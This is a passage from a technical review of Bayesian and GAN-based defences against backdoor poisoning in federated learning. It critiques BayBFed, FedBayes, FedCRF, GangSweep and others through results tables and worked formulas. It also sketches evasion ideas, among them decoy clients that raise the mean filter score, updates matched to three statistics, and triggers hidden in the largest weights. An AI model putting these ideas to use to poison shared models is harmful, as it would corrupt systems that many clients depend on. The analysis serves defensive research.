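| FMNIST | 71.0 | 2.0 | 85.5 | 85.3 |

The 2% left on FMNIST does not necessarily mean that a backdoor survived, because a model without one also misclassifies some triggered images as the target class. On CIFAR-10, federated training without an attacker reached 92.6%, 0.4 points higher than with BayBFed. Kumari and colleagues report true positive and true negative rates of 100% for CIFAR-10, Reddit and the traffic data. The CIFAR-10 rates stayed at 100% even when each client held images mainly from one class.

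Accuracy also stayed at about 92.2% in that extreme case, which is surprising because data this skewed normally slow training greatly, as McMahan and colleagues found on MNIST. The most likely explanation is that the runs were short and started from a model that had already learned its task. One experiment, which varied the number of clients from 40 to 90, covers only about ten rounds. Short runs on a trained model are a fair test of whether a backdoor gets in, but they are too short to show what happens to the model if the filter discards honest clients for hundreds of rounds.

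In the second attack, an edge-case attack, malicious clients mislabel rare inputs that honest clients seldom hold, so honest training does little to dilute the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, BayBFed reduced the backdoor success rate from 33.16% to 4.02%, but main-task accuracy fell 5.6 points, from 88.42% to 82.82%. The model gave the attacker's label to 11.22% of these inputs even before the attack, so BayBFed brought the rate well below that of an unattacked model. The filter may have rejected many honest updates, but Kumari and colleagues give no true negative rate for this attack.

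BayBFed's evaluation also tests seven other defences, including FLAME, against the constrain-and-scale attack. Krum, FoolsGold, Auror and AFA compare updates or their weights and discard or reduce the influence of suspicious ones. DP limits the size of each update and adds noise, and Median takes the middle value of each weight. Each table cell gives the backdoor success rate, followed by main-task accuracy.

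| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 100.0 / 56.7 | 100.0 / 9.6 | 100.0 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 100.0 / 52.3 | 0.0 / 22.5 | 100.0 / 99.2 |
| Auror | 100.0 / 26.1 | 100.0 / 22.5 | 100.0 / 96.6 |
| AFA | 0.0 / 91.7 | 100.0 / 22.4 | 100.0 / 87.4 |
| DP | 0.0 / 78.9 | 14.0 / 18.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| Median | 0.0 / 50.1 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 87.7 |
| FLAME | 0.0 / 91.9 | 0.0 / 22.3 | 0.0 / 99.8 |
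| BayBFed | 0.0 / 92.2 | 0.0 / 22.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 |

Krum fails completely because it keeps a single update as the next global model, so if it picks a poisoned update, the attacker's model becomes the global model. Only Median, FLAME and BayBFed stopped the backdoor on all three datasets, and Median ruined the image classifier.

That leaves FLAME as the serious rival, with accuracy 0.2 to 0.3 points below BayBFed's. Kumari and colleagues argue that even 0.2 points matter for network traffic, where two false alarms in every thousand packets would lead users to ignore the alerts. They also report that FLAME wrongly excluded 17 honest updates in the network traffic test, while BayBFed excluded none. But they do not report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so the accuracy figures alone are too close to rank the two.

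### The adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows the filter can train against it. Kumari and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients, ten of them malicious. The malicious clients used the constrain-and-scale loss, which weights the classification loss by $\alpha$ and an evasion term by $1-\alpha$. Here the evasion term penalised an unusual base measure $H_i$, and the researchers tried three values of $\alpha$.

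| $\alpha$ | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Backdoor success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 0% | 92.33% |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 92.25% |
| 0.0 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 0% | 92.14% |

At $\alpha = 0$ every malicious update passed the filter, yet the backdoor success rate stayed at zero. Kumari and colleagues conclude that undetected malicious updates do not reduce BayBFed's effectiveness. But at $\alpha = 0$ the classification loss has no weight, so the malicious clients were not training on any labels, including the attacker's, and had no backdoor to insert. At $\alpha = 1$ the evasion term has no weight, so the attack is an ordinary backdoor attack.

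Only the run at $\alpha = 0.5$ tests an attacker who tries to hide the backdoor. A real attacker would also search between 0 and 0.5 for the largest $\alpha$ that still gets past the filter.

Weighting the two losses equally, at $\alpha = 0.5$, may not have given them equal influence on training. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, point out that training neglects a loss term whose values are tiny next to the others, such as an evasion loss of 0.0001 beside a main loss of 10. The base measure is an average of network weights, usually a small fraction of one, so the evasion term could have had almost no effect. Krauß and Dmitrienko define a stronger attacker who first scales every loss to the size of the largest and then sets their relative weights. They report that this attacker could circumvent all nine defences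 they tried.

What would such an attacker imitate? Kumari and colleagues argue that it cannot estimate the cluster distributions, because the server calculates them during the run. By the formulas in the previous section, it doesn't need to. Apart from the client's own history, an update affects its score through only three numbers:

- the average of its weights
- its distance from the global model
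- the cosine of its angle to the global model

Kumari and colleagues allow the attacker to train an honest update on its own clean data, from which it can measure all three values. It can then add three penalties to its loss to train a backdoored update with the same values. Three conditions constrain a model with a million weights very little, so the attacker has many ways to fit in a backdoor.

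Matching the distance would stop the attacker from enlarging its update. But in the experiments by Lian and colleagues, four malicious clients out of 100 planted a strong backdoor without enlarging their updates. The same approach may work against BayBFed, but this is a prediction from the formulas and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

A second adaptive test in the appendix, also on CIFAR-10, varies the share of poisoned examples in the malicious clients' data. Without a defence, the backdoor success rate stayed at zero up to a share of 10% and began to rise at 11%. BayBFed identified every malicious update at every share tested, down to 1%. This suggests that it can catch attackers who poison only a little of their data, but the attackers in this test did not try to imitate an honest client's score.

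It is also odd that the filter caught updates too weak to plant a backdoor. It may have been reacting to something else that set malicious clients apart, such as their enlarged updates. The same figures weaken the evidence from another experiment, in which BayBFed "eliminated" backdoors at shares of 5%, 10% and 50%. If the set-ups match, the 5% and 10% runs contained no working backdoor.

### What the mean rule costs

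BayBFed's main rule keeps an update only if its score is below the round's mean score. In a round with no attacker and four honest clients scoring 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the mean is 0.275, so the server rejects the last two, half of the honest updates. The same happens in larger rounds whenever the scores spread evenly around their mean. If a few honest scores are much higher than the rest, they raise the mean and the server rejects fewer updates.

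Kumari and colleagues report no BayBFed run with only honest clients. The closest is the adaptive run at $\alpha = 0$, where no update carried a backdoor. In that run, the server rejected three honest clients out of 20 and accepted all ten malicious ones. A federated system may go for months without an attack, so the filter would mostly run under conditions that were not tested.

The losses do the most harm if they fall on the same clients every time. The score is meant to measure how unusual an update is, so a hospital with rare cases, or a phone whose owner writes in a minority language, may score above the mean in round after round. Krauß and Dmitrienko designed their own filter, MESAS, with this problem in mind. It applies statistical tests to six measures of each update, partly so that it can detect when a round contains no attack and remove nothing.

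The mean also fails in the opposite direction, because one extreme score can hide a milder one. Suppose that a malicious client joins the four honest ones with a score of 0.80. The mean is 0.38, and the server rejects only the malicious update. Now the attacker adds a second client whose update is so strange that it scores 4.0:

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.80 + 4.0}{6} = 0.98 .$$

The server rejects the 4.0 and accepts the 0.80. An attacker with several clients could sacrifice one as a decoy in every round. The attacker would not need to know the honest scores exactly, since a more extreme decoy leaves more room for error.

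This trick does not work against a median, because the median does not depend on how far away the highest score is. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the filter SafeFL that accepts a client only if its loss on artificial data is below the median. In the example, where the median score is 0.325, a rule of this kind would reject both malicious updates, but also the honest client at 0.35. Such a rule always rejects at least half of the clients, even when no one is attacking.

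### Checking the formulas

Readers can correct some of the errors in the BayBFed paper themselves, and these don't affect how BayBFed works. The definition of the Jensen-Shannon divergence uses a distribution $m$ without explaining that it is the average of the other two. The sum in the posterior formula uses the same letter for its running index and its upper limit. The text also describes the filter AFA as ineffective on Reddit but gives a backdoor success rate of 0%, where the table has 100%.

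As printed, the duplicate test in the filtering pseudocode never accepts any client. This is probably a slip too, but a more troublesome one, because Kumari and colleagues attribute their perfect result on network traffic to detecting equal scores. The code that produced that result therefore probably differs from the pseudocode.

Kumari and colleagues describe each Bernoulli toss as deciding whether an update has a particular value, but their formula adds up the values themselves. Negative values break the model because the Beta update adds the sum of the data to $a$. With a concentration of 5 and a prior guess of 0.01, $a$ starts at 0.05. A million weights with an average of −0.01 add up to −10,000, so the new $a$ is −9,999.95. Both parameters of a Beta distribution must be positive, so this posterior does not exist.

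Kumari and colleagues cite Thibaux and Jordan for their posterior update rule, but the factor multiplying the sum in its data term differs from the standard one, which also appears in a theorem in *On Approximations of the Beta Process in Latent Feature Models* (2014). The gap grows from round to round. As an example, assume a million weights, a starting concentration of 5, an initial base measure of 0.01, and a client whose weights average 0.012 in its first round and 0.020 after that.

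| Client's round | Average weight sent | Base measure, BayBFed's formula | Base measure, standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0024 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0012 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0008 | 0.017 |

The standard formula gives a running average of what the client has sent, while BayBFed's summary fades towards zero.

This is a fault in the method, but it may hardly change the scores. Suppose that the initial global model's weights have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Two clients send weights that average 0.012. One is honest, and its cosine to the global model is 0.96; the other has enlarged its update, and its cosine is 0.21. Putting the two first-round base measures from the table into the formula for the client's distribution $p$ gives these heights:

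| | $p$ with base measure 0.0024 | $p$ with base measure 0.012 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.242 | 0.245 |
| Enlarged update | 0.00008 | 0.00009 |

Correcting the base measure changes the honest client's value by about 1%. The cosine changes it by a factor of about three thousand, because a small cosine makes the outer normal curve so narrow that its density is close to zero where the formula evaluates it. This matches the near-zero values of $p$ that Kumari and colleagues observed for malicious updates.

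If real models behave like this example, BayBFed's filtering depends mostly on the angle and very little on the Beta process. It would then be more similar than it appears to the older filters, which its designers criticise for relying on angles and distances. A run with the base measure fixed at zero would show whether this is true, but they do not report one.

The plotted divergence scores of about 5 and 10 exceed the maximum for true probability distributions. Since $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$, neither can be more than twice $m$ at any point. The logarithms in the formula, and therefore the divergence, never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. This is the earlier maximum of 1, expressed in natural logarithms.

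If the lists of curve heights do not add up to one, the maximum score rises in proportion to their totals. A score of 5 is then possible only if the two lists' totals average at least $5/0.693$, or 7.2, and a score of 10 only if they average at least 14.4.

Normalising the lists seems the obvious correction and would limit what a decoy can hide, but it might also disable the filter. With scores capped at 0.693, the decoy in the earlier example could hide only a malicious score below 0.36, barely above the highest honest one. However, the sign of a malicious update is that its $p$ is close to zero, and a distribution that adds up to one cannot be close to zero everywhere. Scaling each list to a total of one removes that difference in height and leaves only differences in shape. BayBFed would have to be tested again from the beginning with the corrected formula, because the 2023 results come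 from the uncorrected version.

### Later tests by others

There still seems to be no independent test of BayBFed. Dou and colleagues cite it but leave it out of the ten defences they compare with SafeFL. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines nine filters on non-IID data, but not BayBFed. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also omits it from the defences it tests against an adversary who sees every honest update before sending its own. Part of the reason may be that the published description of BayBFed leaves so many choices to the programmer.

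The later studies tested some of BayBFed's rivals from the 2023 comparison, and their results are grounds for caution. FLAME had a backdoor success rate of zero in all three of the 2023 tests. Ye and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 25 per round and 30% of them malicious. The attack split the trigger into pieces, and each malicious client planted one. FLAME coped with most kinds of non-IID data, but the backdoor success rate reached 91.87% when the mix of classes differed very strongly between clients. FoolsGold failed whenever the mix of classes was skewed. Fenaux and colleagues broke both Krum and FLAME with a small minority of malicious clients.

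These results suggest that a perfect score in one laboratory's set-up is weak evidence about performance in another. They do not prove that BayBFed would fail in the same way, since its own non-IID test included very strong skew. The benchmark paper *BackFed* reports related problems across the field. Experimental settings were severely inconsistent between studies, and bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated the attacks' reported performance.

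BayBFed's designers do not appear to have answered the questions about its formulas or its adaptive test. In *FreqFed* (2023), which presents a later filter, three of them concede that BayBFed may miss some malicious updates if the attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. The later filter converts each update into frequencies, much as audio software does with sound, and clusters the results. They describe it as effective without assumptions about the clients' data. When Ye and colleagues tested the filter under the same strong class skew that defeated FLAME, the backdoor success rate was 93.45%.

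## Other Bayesian filters: weighting updates by probability

BayBFed either accepts an update in full or discards it. A server can instead keep every update and multiply each by a coefficient before averaging, using smaller coefficients for updates that look less probable. The term here is "coefficient" because "weights" already means the numbers inside a model. This approach avoids discarding updates from honest clients with unusual data, but it can leave a malicious client with some influence.

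### FedBayes: comparing clients with the previous model

Vucovich, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *FedBayes*, compare every weight that a client sends with the same weight in the previous global model. For each layer of that model, the server calculates the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights and draws the matching normal curve. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of the curve that lies below $x$. If the old value is $g$ and client $i$ sends $c_i$, the coefficient and the new global value are

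$$P_i = 1 - 100\,\bigl|\Phi(g) - \Phi(c_i)\bigr|, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_i P_i\, c_i}{\sum_i P_i}.$$

The absolute difference in the formula is the probability that a random draw from the distribution falls between the old and new values. It is a distance measured in probability, not a posterior, because the formula does not apply Bayes' rule. Vucovich and colleagues multiplied it by 100 because the differences between malicious and honest clients were very small.

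The printed formula omits the bars and doesn't stop the coefficient from falling below zero. Code needs both corrections, for example when a layer has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 and the old value is 0.

| Client sends | Coefficient as printed | With the bars and a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| −0.0004 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 35.1 | 0 |
| −0.05 | −33.1 | 0 |

The corrected formula still has a gap because only 0.135% of a normal curve lies more than three standard deviations above its mean. If a weight is already that large, a client can raise it to any value and the weight's coefficient stays above 0.86. An attacker could therefore try to place a backdoor in the largest weights of each layer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

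For their own tests, Vucovich and colleagues split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into nine parts, trained a starting model on one part and gave the others to eight clients. Every client held all classes in similar proportions. One client stamped a cross on 70% of its images and labelled them "2" in MNIST or "bird" in CIFAR-10. Over 100 rounds, accuracy rose from about 80% to 98% on MNIST and from about 60% to 67% on CIFAR-10. Half the test images carried the cross, so a fully backdoored model would have scored about 50%.

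The FedBayes paper does not report a backdoor success rate, but the model's accuracy limits what that rate could be. On MNIST, even if all the errors fell on triggered images, the model misclassified at most 4% of them. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation allows up to 66%, so that result gives little information about the backdoor. The paper compares FedBayes only with ordinary averaging methods, not with other defences. FedBayes began to fail when more than 35% of clients were malicious.

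### Honesty as a hidden variable

The best documented of the recent methods infers which clients are honest without a reference model. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) begin by seeking the $K-M$ updates that lie closest to their own average, where $K$ is the total number of updates and $M$ is the number of malicious ones. Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 20 malicious clients among 100 give about $5 \times 10^{20}$ combinations.

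They therefore give each client a hidden variable, $b_k$, which is 1 if the client is honest and 0 if it is malicious. Before looking at the updates, the server assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of clients is malicious. Honest updates follow a normal distribution around a common centre $\bar w$:

$$p(w_k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_k-\bar w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

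The server looks for the centre, the spread and the probabilities of honesty $\pi_k$ that maximise

$$\sum_k \Bigl[\,\pi_k \ln\bigl((1-\varepsilon)\,p(w_k)\bigr) + (1-\pi_k)\ln \varepsilon + H(\pi_k)\Bigr], \qquad H(\pi) = -\pi\ln\pi-(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi).$$

The first term rewards trust in updates near the centre. The second makes distrust cheaper when the assumed malicious share is larger. $H$ is highest at a probability of one half, so it holds the server back from certainty that the evidence does not support. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi_k$ to zero gives the posterior odds that a client is honest:

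$$\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\; p(w_k).$$

The best value of $\varepsilon$ is one minus the average of the $\pi_k$, so nobody has to tell the server how many clients are malicious. *Adaptive Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables* (2023) developed this kind of inference for corrupted data in general. In each round of federated learning, the server does the following:

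1. It calculates $\bar w$ and $\sigma^2$ from the plain average of the updates.
2. It calculates every $\pi_k$ from the formula for the odds.
3. It recalculates $\bar w$ and $\sigma^2$, with the $\pi_k$ as coefficients.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, and $\bar w$ becomes the new global model.

The published algorithm sets every $\pi_k$ to 1 at the start. This makes $\varepsilon$ zero and the odds infinite, so every $\pi_k$ stays at 1 and the result is the plain average. The code behind the published results presumably uses a different starting value. Starting at 0.5 works in the following example.

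### Three honest updates and a distant one

Follow a single weight, as in the earlier example of model replacement. Three honest clients send 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and a malicious client sends 3.50. The plain average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30. For the first client, the density is

$$p = \frac{1}{1.30\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(0.48-1.25)^2}{2 \times 1.30^2}\right) = 0.258.$$

With every $\pi_k$ at 0.5, the prior odds are 1, so the posterior is $0.258/1.258 = 0.205$. The same calculation for the other clients, repeated until the values settle, gives:

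| Pass | $\pi$ for 0.48 | $\pi$ for 0.50 | $\pi$ for 0.52 | $\pi$ for 3.50 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.001 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.734 | 0.567 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| Settled | 0.969 | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.000 | 0.50 |

A filter that rejected the fourth update outright would also get 0.50. Repeating the weighting matters because after one pass the malicious client still has 9% of the total weight, which raises the average to 0.78. The low probabilities in the second pass do no harm, since only their proportions affect the average.

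A more cautious attacker gets a better result. If the malicious client sends 0.56, all four probabilities rise to 1 and the average is 0.515. Always dropping the farthest update would return 0.50 but, like BayBFed's mean rule, would also drop honest clients when there is no attacker.

The outcome also depends on units. In the formula for the odds, the server in effect compares each honest density with a fixed value of 1, and the density shrinks as the values get larger. If all four values are a hundred times as large, the variance keeps shrinking and the procedure ends up giving weight only to the client in the middle. Karakulev and colleagues divide the distances by $\sigma^2$ to make them independent of scale, but the factor in front of the exponential makes the result depend on scale again. Implementers should therefore check how the coefficients behave at the scale of the actual model.

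### What the tests of hidden honesty found

Karakulev and colleagues ran 20 clients on MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10, with mildly and moderately non-IID data. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients drew a small pattern of parallel lines on images of class 0 and labelled them as class 8. These are the backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10 with the more strongly non-IID data:

| Method | 20% malicious | 40% malicious |
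|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99% | 100% |
| Median of each weight | 47% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 15% | 96% |
| Multi-Krum | 8% | 8% |
| Hidden honesty | 8% | 8% |

Main-task accuracy was 91% or 92% throughout. Class 0 is aeroplanes and class 8 is ships, so the remaining 8% may be mostly ordinary confusion between the two. Multi-Krum did equally well, but the researchers had set the number of updates it keeps to suit the number of attackers. The Bayesian method did not need this setting. It matched the accuracy of plain averaging when there was no attack, and it remained effective when malicious clients attacked only in some rounds.

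It was weaker against random noise on FMNIST. With 40% of clients malicious, its accuracy was 83% to 85%, compared with 89% for Multi-Krum. None of the tests included an attacker who knew the rule and kept their update close to the centre.

Karakulev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the result can lie from the honest average. The squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared spread of the honest updates, with

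$$\kappa = 4\left(1+\frac{M}{K-2M}\right).$$

For 20 clients, $\kappa$ is 5.3 with four malicious clients and 22 with nine. Non-IID data weaken the guarantee further because they increase the spread of the honest clients' updates. The proof covers only the original search for the best subset, not the Bayesian approximation that the server runs.

### FedXPro: a prior from the same round

Indrasiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *FedXPro*, designed a filter for networks of small connected devices, although they assume that the clients are a limited number of organisations. Despite its use of Bayesian inference, FedXPro rejects clients outright, as BayBFed does. Its prior comes from the current round:

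1. The server finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.
2. It measures each client's distance from that point and treats the nearest half of the clients, or fewer, as trustworthy.
3. It turns each trusted distance into a bell curve. These curves are the prior.
4. It draws a similar curve for every client and tries to rebuild it from the trusted curves.
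5. It rejects any client whose rebuilt curve adds up to almost nothing, and applies federated averaging to the rest.

A small fixed network does the rebuilding. Let $x$ be the client's curve, $W$ the table of trusted curves, $V$ the same table turned on its side and rescaled, and $p$ the contribution of each trusted curve. The network repeats three calculations, in which $\odot$ and $\oslash$ multiply and divide entry by entry:

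$$r = Vp, \qquad e = x \oslash (r+\varepsilon_2), \qquad p \leftarrow (p+\varepsilon_1)\odot We.$$

$r$ is the rebuilt curve, and $e$ shows where it is still too low or too high. The two small constants prevent division by zero and keep $p$ from getting stuck at zero. If $x$ overlaps none of the trusted curves, $We$ is close to zero, and so is any curve rebuilt from it. The cutoff for the sum of $r$ is $10^{-6}$. One formula in the paper labels clients below this cutoff as honest, but the text and pseudocode reject them.

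Indrasiri and colleagues leave the width of the bell curves to the implementer, though it can determine whether the filter rejects a malicious client. Suppose the trusted distances are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and a malicious client is at 4.0. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.2, they barely overlap and the server rejects the client, but with a standard deviation of 1 they overlap enough for it to pass. The filter also reduces each update to a single distance, so it cannot distinguish two updates equally far from the median in opposite directions.

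The tests of FedXPro used 50 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers flipped labels, added noise to images or altered them using the model's gradients. Under these attacks, FedXPro reached 94.1% accuracy on MNIST, 91.5% on FMNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10, close to the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack. Under label flipping, plain averaging fell to 22.7% on CIFAR-10. When malicious clients using one type of attack outnumbered honest ones, the detection rate dropped to zero. None of the attacks planted a trigger, so the results do not show whether FedXPro stops backdoors.

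### When a small coefficient is still too large

A coefficient near zero has the same effect as rejecting the update, but many soft methods give malicious clients much larger coefficients. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) measured the coefficients of FLTrust, which is not Bayesian and uses labelled clean data on the server. With ten clients, the malicious clients' share of the average fell from 34.3% to 18.2%, and every client kept a positive coefficient in every round. The backdoor success rate fell from 21.9% to 1.8%, which the paper describes as slowing the backdoor rather than eliminating it. Most of the malicious clients' data were clean, so their updates still partly agreed with the server's.

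*Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) also treats each client's reliability as a hidden variable. Its method, FedCRF, uses three possible labels for each client: 1 to keep its update, 0.25 to reduce it and 0 to exclude it. The prior probability of label $y$ is proportional to $\rho^y(1-\rho)^{1-y}$, where $\rho$ is the client's reliability score, between 0 and 1. The server then adjusts the probabilities five times so that clients with similar updates tend to get similar labels, and weights each client's update by its expected label.

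Before those adjustments, a client with a score of 0.9 gets a coefficient of 0.80, and a client with a score of 0.1 gets 0.15. If four of 20 clients are malicious and score 0.1, while the rest score 0.9, the malicious clients make up 4.5% of the total weight. If all four send the same backdoored change enlarged tenfold, the global model still moves 45% of the way towards the backdoor in one round.

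Kirilenko and colleagues tested FedCRF with 20% of clients malicious, against model replacement with tenfold scaling and against Neurotoxin, which avoids the weights that changed most in the previous global update. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, with one writer per client. Zeno, included for comparison, rejects the clients whose models do worst on labelled clean data. Each table cell gives the backdoor success rate for model replacement, then for Neurotoxin.

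| Method | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FedCRF, no server data | 32.6% / 8.0% | 99.6% / 99.9% |
| FedCRF, ten labelled clean examples per class | 2.5% / 1.9% | 99.6% / 100.0% |
| Zeno, same clean data | 1.9% / 1.6% | 98.6% / 100.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.5% / 1.5% | 1.7% / 13.8% |

Among these methods, only Multi-Krum kept most of the backdoor out on FEMNIST, but its main-task accuracy was 66% to 67%, compared with 72% to 74% for FedCRF. Rejecting clients outright is not enough, since Zeno also does this and failed. Zeno's score measures performance on clean inputs, where a backdoored model behaves normally. The choice between soft weighting and rejection therefore matters less than whether the score can separate malicious clients from honest ones.

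### What the methods take for granted

| Method | Assumed shape | Honest majority | Trustworthy earlier model | Test with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBayes | Each layer's weights follow a normal curve | Not stated; fails above 35% malicious | Yes | Yes, judged by accuracy |
| Hidden honesty | Honest updates spread normally around one centre | Yes | No | Yes |
| FedXPro | Honest updates lie close together | Yes | No | No |
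| FedCRF | Honest updates resemble the median, or do well on clean data | Needed for its medians | No | Yes |

Honest clients must be the majority among those chosen in each round. With non-IID data, the assumption of a single centre may be harder to meet than this one, because honest clients can form several groups and a small group looks like an attack. FedCRF links similar clients, but this only partly allows for such groups, since its version without server data still scores every client against one median.

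*A Secure and Private Distributed Bayesian Federated Learning Design* (2026) has devices exchange models without a central server and give less weight to those from suspected attackers. It reports accuracy gains of 13% and 30% over two schemes that let poisoned updates in, but accuracy gains do not show that a defence stops backdoors.

### A prior taken from a poisoned model

FedBayes depends most on an earlier model, which is described as the pre-trained starting model in some passages and the previous global model in others. If the starting model is the prior, a weight near the mean in the layer with a standard deviation of 0.05 gets a coefficient of zero once it has moved by about 0.00125, so even honest training would eventually lose its influence. Using the previous global model as the prior avoids this, but that model can contain a backdoor that got through in an earlier round.

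Suppose that a weight is 0 in a clean model and that the backdoor needs it to be 0.010. While the previous model is clean, a malicious client that sends 0.010 gets a coefficient of zero. Now suppose that the backdoor has entered the global model, perhaps before the server switched on the filter. The malicious client sends 0.010 again, which matches the previous model exactly, and gets a coefficient of 1. Seven honest clients happen to train the weight down to 0.0085. Their change is too large for the formula, so each gets a coefficient of zero. The results are

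$$\text{FedBayes: } 0.0100, \qquad \text{plain averaging: } \frac{7\times 0.0085 + 0.010}{8} = 0.0087.$$

The filter now protects the backdoor from the clients that would have weakened it. The effect is milder when honest clients make smaller changes, but the filter still favours clients that leave the poisoned weight unchanged.

Methods that judge each round separately avoid this error, but they still have trouble when the shared model is already poisoned. Honest updates cluster around the model they start from, so an update that preserves the backdoor looks normal. An update that removes it would stand out, and the server might reject it. Tracking each client's past behavior creates another weakness. *A Markov-Bayesian Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in IoT Federated Learning* (2025) combines Bayesian inference with a reputation that the server tracks over time. An attacker could try to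 build a good reputation before sending its first poisoned update.

One remedy is to compare clients with a model that the server trains on its own labelled clean data. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested this on network traffic with a filter called RepGuard, which also mixes the server's update into the average. With a moderate trigger, the backdoor success rate was 49%, rising to 71% when they removed the server's update, though the results varied widely over the six runs. With a trigger five times as strong, the rate was about 97% on the same dataset, even with the clean data.

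## Repairing a model with a GAN and a clean dataset

RepGuard uses its clean data to judge client updates and dilute the poisoned ones. A server can also use clean data to repair the poisoned model itself. The most direct repair would be to train the model on triggered images with their correct labels, but the server does not know the trigger. It does have the model, so it can search for inputs that produce the same response as the trigger. Two kinds of repair use a GAN for this search.

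Trigger recovery looks for the trigger, adds it to clean images and retrains the model on them with their true labels. Adversarial distillation generates whole samples that set off the backdoor and trains the model to match a clean model's outputs on them. Both methods need clean data, but at different steps.

### How GangSweep recovers a trigger

In *GangSweep*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020) developed GAN-based trigger recovery for centrally trained models. They considered a user who downloads a trained image classifier from an online collection. The user has a small set of clean labelled images for checking the model, but none of the original training data.

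In GangSweep, the suspect classifier $f$ replaces the discriminator, and its weights stay fixed, so only the generator learns. The generator takes a clean image $x$ instead of random noise and returns a pattern $G(x)$ of the same size. The classifier then labels the sum $x + G(x)$.

The user does not know the attacker's target label and therefore tries every label in turn. For a candidate label $t$, the generator learns to minimise

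$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert G(x)\rVert_2 + \alpha\,\max\Bigl(\max_{i\neq t} f(x+G(x))_i - f(x+G(x))_t,\; 0\Bigr),$$

where $f(\cdot)_i$ is the classifier's probability for label $i$. The first term is the size of the pattern. The second measures how far the classifier is from answering $t$. Suppose that $t$ is "deer" and that the classifier gives a patterned photo of a car 80% for "car" and 10% for "deer". The second term, before multiplying by $\alpha$, is then 0.70. Once "deer" overtakes "car", the term is zero and only the size of the pattern counts. The generator therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier answer "deer", and in a backdoored model the trigger is an unusually easy way to do that.

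The factor $\alpha$ starts at 2. After that, it is 2 whenever the first term is smaller than the second, and ½ whenever it is larger. GangSweep's formula has an adjustable constant in place of the zero here. A negative constant requires the target label's score to exceed the others by a margin, while a positive one would let the generator stop too early.

An implementation also has to put the two terms on a comparable scale. A 4×4 white patch on a black background changes 16 pixels by 1, so its size is $\sqrt{16} = 4$. Leaving the image unchanged gives a loss of at most 2, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1 and $\alpha$ never exceeds 2. With the formula as printed, leaving the image unchanged can therefore give a lower loss than reproducing the trigger. The working code probably scales down the pattern's size, for example by dividing it by the number of pixels.

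This step needs clean images but not their labels, since only the image and the candidate label enter the formula.

Zhu, Ning and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST classifier with a trigger in the lower right corner and "8" as the target label. Given images of a 2 and a 6, the generator produced nearly the same pattern for label 8, and that pattern resembled the trigger. For label 0, which had no backdoor, the patterns differed from image to image. Producing the same output from many inputs is a failure in an ordinary GAN, but here it is the sign of a backdoor.

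They also compared the generator with older methods that follow the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each pixel. On a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger was a white square, three of these methods changed scattered pixels, which differed between two images of cars. Neural Cleanse, which also uses gradients, found only one of two triggers in the bottom corners, because finding one already brings its loss close to zero.

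Gradients may still be useful. *DeTrigger* (2024) uses them to identify triggers in federated learning and adds a step that separates the trigger from noise specific to each image.

### Telling a trigger from an ordinary weakness

Small changes can fool almost any image classifier, so the generator finds patterns even for many labels that have no backdoor. GangSweep must distinguish these patterns from triggers.

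It first measures persistence. The program takes the pattern made for one image and adds it to other images of the same class. If more than 90% of them get the candidate label, that label is suspect. The program then compares the classifier's raw class scores before and after adding the pattern. With $\varphi(x)$ for the list of scores and $x' = x + G(x)$, it calculates

$$D = \max \varphi(x') - \max \varphi(x), \qquad V = \mathrm{var}\bigl(\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\bigr).$$

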